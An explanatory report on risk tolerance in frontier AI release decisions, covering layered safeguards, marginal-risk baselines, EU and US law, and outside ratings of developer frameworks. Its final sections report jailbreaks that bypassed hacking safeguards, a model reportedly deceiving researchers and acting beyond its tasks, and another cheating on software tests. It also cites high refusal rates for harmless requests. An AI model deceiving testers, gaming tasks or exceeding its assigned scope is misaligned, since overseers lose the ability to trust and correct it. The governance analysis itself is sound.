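Adding layers can lower risk, but how many are enough depends on how much risk a government will tolerate. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model, and a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, as in the earlier example. On average, two layers would let through about 18 attempts a year, three about 11, and four about 10. A government that tolerated 20 could stop at two layers, while one that tolerated 12 would need three. If it tolerated only 5, no number of layers of this kind would be enough,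 and the developer would have to deal with the common cause or withhold the model.

Each layer also blocks some harmless requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the combined safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% predicted from testing the layers separately. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% shows that a developer can do far better, but in a popular product even a small rate means many harmless requests are refused.

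If each layer independently blocked 1% of harmless requests, and users made ten million of them a day, adding a fourth layer would block about 97,000 more harmless requests every day. It would prevent less than one successful attempt a year. That trade-off could be worthwhile if a single success might start a pandemic, but very bad if the worst result were a convincing scam email.

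## How risk is accepted without an agreed tolerance

A company that releases a general-purpose AI model has accepted whatever risk the model poses, even if it has not written down a limit. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found "no established mechanism" for validating such decisions before release. An AI developer can usually release a model as soon as it considers the model safe, whereas an aircraft maker must also convince a regulator that a new design is safe before an airline can carry passengers in it.

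### Inside a release decision

The developer holds most of the evidence. It knows how it trained the model, has the full test results, and often has internal systems more capable than anything it sells. Independent researchers cannot build a comparable model to check the results, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer also compares the evidence with a criterion, usually its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review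 the decision, and the board can reverse it.

At other companies, different people make the final decision. Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, then sent their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee decides. NVIDIA requires a business unit leader to approve models at its second-highest risk level and an independent committee to approve those at the highest. An advantage of NVIDIA's rule is that the people who want to release the riskiest models don't decide whether to approve them.

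Few people outside this circle can object effectively. Anthropic's staff could anonymously report a breach of the policy, but a decision can follow the policy and still accept too much risk. The company also promised a review by an outside party about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could report that Anthropic had skipped a test, but not that it should have withheld the model. People who might be harmed have even less say, since almost no developer commits to seeking public input on its risk tolerance.

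For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders can then criticise the decision, though usually after people have started using the model. Outsiders know much less about decisions to use a model inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that there may be few rules for doing so.

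Developers also tend to accept risks one category at a time. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of disaster from each of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 250 a year. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often have no explicit rule for judging the total risk.

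Other industries sometimes use a rule called "globally at least equivalent", which allows a higher risk in one place if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This rule is awkward for general-purpose AI because the people exposed to the higher risk may not benefit from the reduction. For example, a model might help hospitals block hackers while helping criminals defraud pensioners.

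### The case for marginal risk

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, comparing it with what is already available instead of with a fixed limit.

The best argument for this criterion is that it isolates the effect of a single decision. Suppose criminals defraud people of $10 billion a year, and a new model would raise this to $10.1 billion (both figures are made up). The existing $10 billion is a serious problem, but withholding the model would prevent only the extra $100 million.

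Marginal risk also helps evaluators decide which models to examine most closely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for downloadable models that are more capable than the best closed ones. Models well below that level would get lighter checks, because people can already get the same abilities elsewhere.

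Koessler and colleagues favour using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. This measure is less useful for harms that AI would create, such as a system escaping its developer's control, because there is no earlier level of that harm to compare with.

### How a moving baseline hides growth

The main objection is that the baseline moves. Suppose a society begins with a risk of 100 expected deaths a year, and each new model adds 5% to the risk left by the last. After n releases, the total risk is:

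Rₙ = 100 × 1.05ⁿ

| Releases | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 6.1 | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 7.8 | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 9.9 | 108% |
| 30 | 432 | 20.6 | 332% |

The total passes 200 with the fifteenth release (ln(2) ÷ ln(1.05) ≈ 14.2), although each developer saw an increase of only 5%. If five companies each released three models a year, and each measured its model against the latest one on the market, the risk would double within a year.

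Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" effect. The 5% is an assumption, and better defences could reduce the total between releases. But a developer that measures only the latest increase would not know whether the total was rising or falling.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In the example, absolute figures would show that the fifteenth release adds almost twice as many deaths as the first. But a limit of five extra deaths per release would still let the total double after 20 releases.

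Measuring every release against a fixed baseline would stop this accumulation. If the limit were a 50% increase over the original 100 deaths, the ninth release would exceed it, because the total would reach 155. The ninth developer could fairly complain that its release had added only seven of the 55 extra deaths and that it was being penalized for everyone else's. A regulator could address this by dividing the allowance among developers in advance, but no single company can do that.

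European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, known by its French initials as GAMAB ("overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues present this as similar to marginal risk, but GAMAB permits no increase, whereas a criterion that allows a small increase with each new system lets those increases compound.

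The choice of baseline can also change the measured increase in risk. Suppose 30 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model, compared with 2 using only a search engine, 27 using the company's previous model and 30 using a rival's model. The increase is then 28, 3 or 0, depending on the baseline, and all three figures are correct. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

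Some developers have written comparisons with competitors into their frameworks. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so the second company to reach a dangerous ability might be exempt. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, lets the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a release. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model without them. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

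Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way to compare two models, but a poor basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives, and that a comparison made at release cannot show how much harm a downloadable model will eventually do.

### What the law requires

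The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories must define criteria for accepting systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. They must also explain in a model report why they are going ahead with a release.

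Ziosi and colleagues add that developers must apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, capabilities that testing missed, and users who get around its safeguards. For example, a company that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster and chooses a threefold margin would need an estimate of 1 in 30,000 or lower.

Under the Code, each developer chooses its own limit, which does not have to be a number such as 1 in 10,000. The developer can express a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or just as "moderate". A regulator can ask what a developer means by "moderate", but will struggle to compare that rating across companies.

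California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more specific about harm. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including those from models they use only internally.

The legislature thus set a level of severity but no maximum probability. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, but the legislature didn't quantify either term. A developer could apparently comply while accepting a 1% annual chance of such an incident, as long as it published its framework and followed it.

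SB 53 may even discourage precise limits. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company can break a promise to stop at a 1 in 10,000 risk, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider" stopping. The law is easier to enforce when a whole document is missing. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the watchdog group The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency reports.

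In 2026, the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers. Audits would address one of the main weaknesses of self-regulation, that outsiders cannot tell whether a company did what it promised. But an audit requirement does not set a risk tolerance, so if a company has never stated one, the auditor can examine only its procedures.

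President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that several national security organisations share responsibility for testing them. This testing gives a public body evidence before release, which the other American measures do not. But the order only requests access, and testers can find a dangerous ability without having a rule for how much danger is too much.

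| Measure | What it adds | Who chooses the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Stated criteria, a safety margin and reasons for release | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a legal definition of catastrophe | The developer, because the law sets no maximum probability |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | An independent audit every year | The audit requirement leaves this open |
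| US executive order of June 2026 | Government access before release | The request for access leaves this open |

Many governments would struggle to enforce a limit even if they had one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as risk mitigation and control over deployment. Most were better prepared in their institutions than in testing, verification or accountability.

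### How outsiders rate the stated tolerances

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, made the most detailed outside assessment of what developers say about risk tolerance. They examined the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood before February 2026, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and a phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One or two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

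To score well on risk tolerance, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area. It might measure risk by economic damage for cyberattacks and by deaths for chemical and biological weapons. Describing a scenario earns some credit, but a full answer combines severity with probability. The company should also seek outside guidance or public input and justify any departure from industry norms.

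Meta scored highest on risk tolerance with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the other companies scored below 10%. Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. OpenAI and xAI give figures for severity, but no company states a maximum probability.

| | Severity | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
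| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
| Britain's nuclear regulator | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year as an upper level |

The lack of a stated probability matters more than the differences in severity. A company that accepted a 1 in 100 annual chance of killing 100 people would be taking 10,000 times as much risk as one that accepted a 1 in a million chance, yet both could describe the harm they want to prevent in the same words.

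Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, so a careless company that writes well would score higher than a careful one that writes little. Their criteria come from earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, and others, and SaferAI helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. They also call their standard aspirational. But the central finding on tolerance hardly depends on their judgement, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

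Companies would also struggle to close the gap by copying each other. A company that adopted the best commitment from any competitor on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerance. No company has set a maximum probability for others to copy.

A developer can also remove a written limit when a model reaches it. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. The company may have had a good reason, but outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers publish a log of changes and explain each one.

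More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave no developer more than a C+ in its July 2026 AI Safety Index, according to the Center for AI Safety. The index covers many safety practices besides risk tolerance, so it cannot show whether companies have become clearer about how much risk they accept.

### Who decided on the releases of 2026

Three releases in 2026 show which criteria companies and governments use in practice. In the first, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. In April, it had judged an earlier model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It gave Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the strict biological and cybersecurity safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic was therefore applying a criterion of residual risk, since it offered the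 public these abilities only with safeguards.

Three days later, the US government overruled that decision. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. The reported reason was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

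Anthropic defended itself by arguing from marginal risk, calling the jailbreak "narrow" and saying that it gave no more help with malicious activities than other public models did. The Center for AI Safety replied that Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, so Fable could pose a similar danger if its safeguards were easy to bypass. Anthropic used other public models as its baseline, while the Center for AI Safety used Mythos 5.

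The US government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, after Anthropic developed a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts "with high accuracy". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. This was much closer to licensing than anything American AI developers had faced before. But "high accuracy" gives other companies no specific limit to design to. A filter that stops 99% of attempts and one that stops 99.99% might both qualify, though the first lets through 100 times as many.

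OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before its public release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. The government's reported concern was again cybersecurity. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classifies the episode as a hazard rather than an incident, because there was no evidence that the model had harmed anyone.

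During the short delay, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered universal jailbreaks for the model's hacking abilities "within hours", and OpenAI says it fixed them before releasing the model to everyone on 9 July. This is a good argument for outside testing before release, but weaker evidence that anyone had decided what level of risk would be acceptable, because finding and fixing a fault does not require a limit on the risk that remains.

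Neither company liked the arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly wrote in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model", and Tech Brew observed that the government's "voluntary" reviews had begun to look less optional. Anthropic asked for a shared framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is, and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Their requests were reasonable, because a company cannot prepare for a criterion it learns about only after finishing the model. Nuclear operators could read their regulators' engineering rules in advance, even before those regulators had numerical limits.

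OpenAI made the third decision itself. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

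OpenAI's decision to hold back a new model is the best evidence from 2026 that a company's own criterion can stop a release. OpenAI had launched several models that month in a race with its competitors, and the new one was expected to be much better at working without human help, so holding it back was probably expensive.

It is harder to tell how much misbehaviour OpenAI was willing to accept. GPT-5.6 had also misbehaved in tests, and METR found that its most capable version cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be catching such behaviour, and OpenAI released the model. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have behaved worse, or its greater independence may have made the same faults more dangerous. OpenAI could explain why it treated the two models differently by publishing how often and how seriously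 a model may deceive its testers before the company withholds it.
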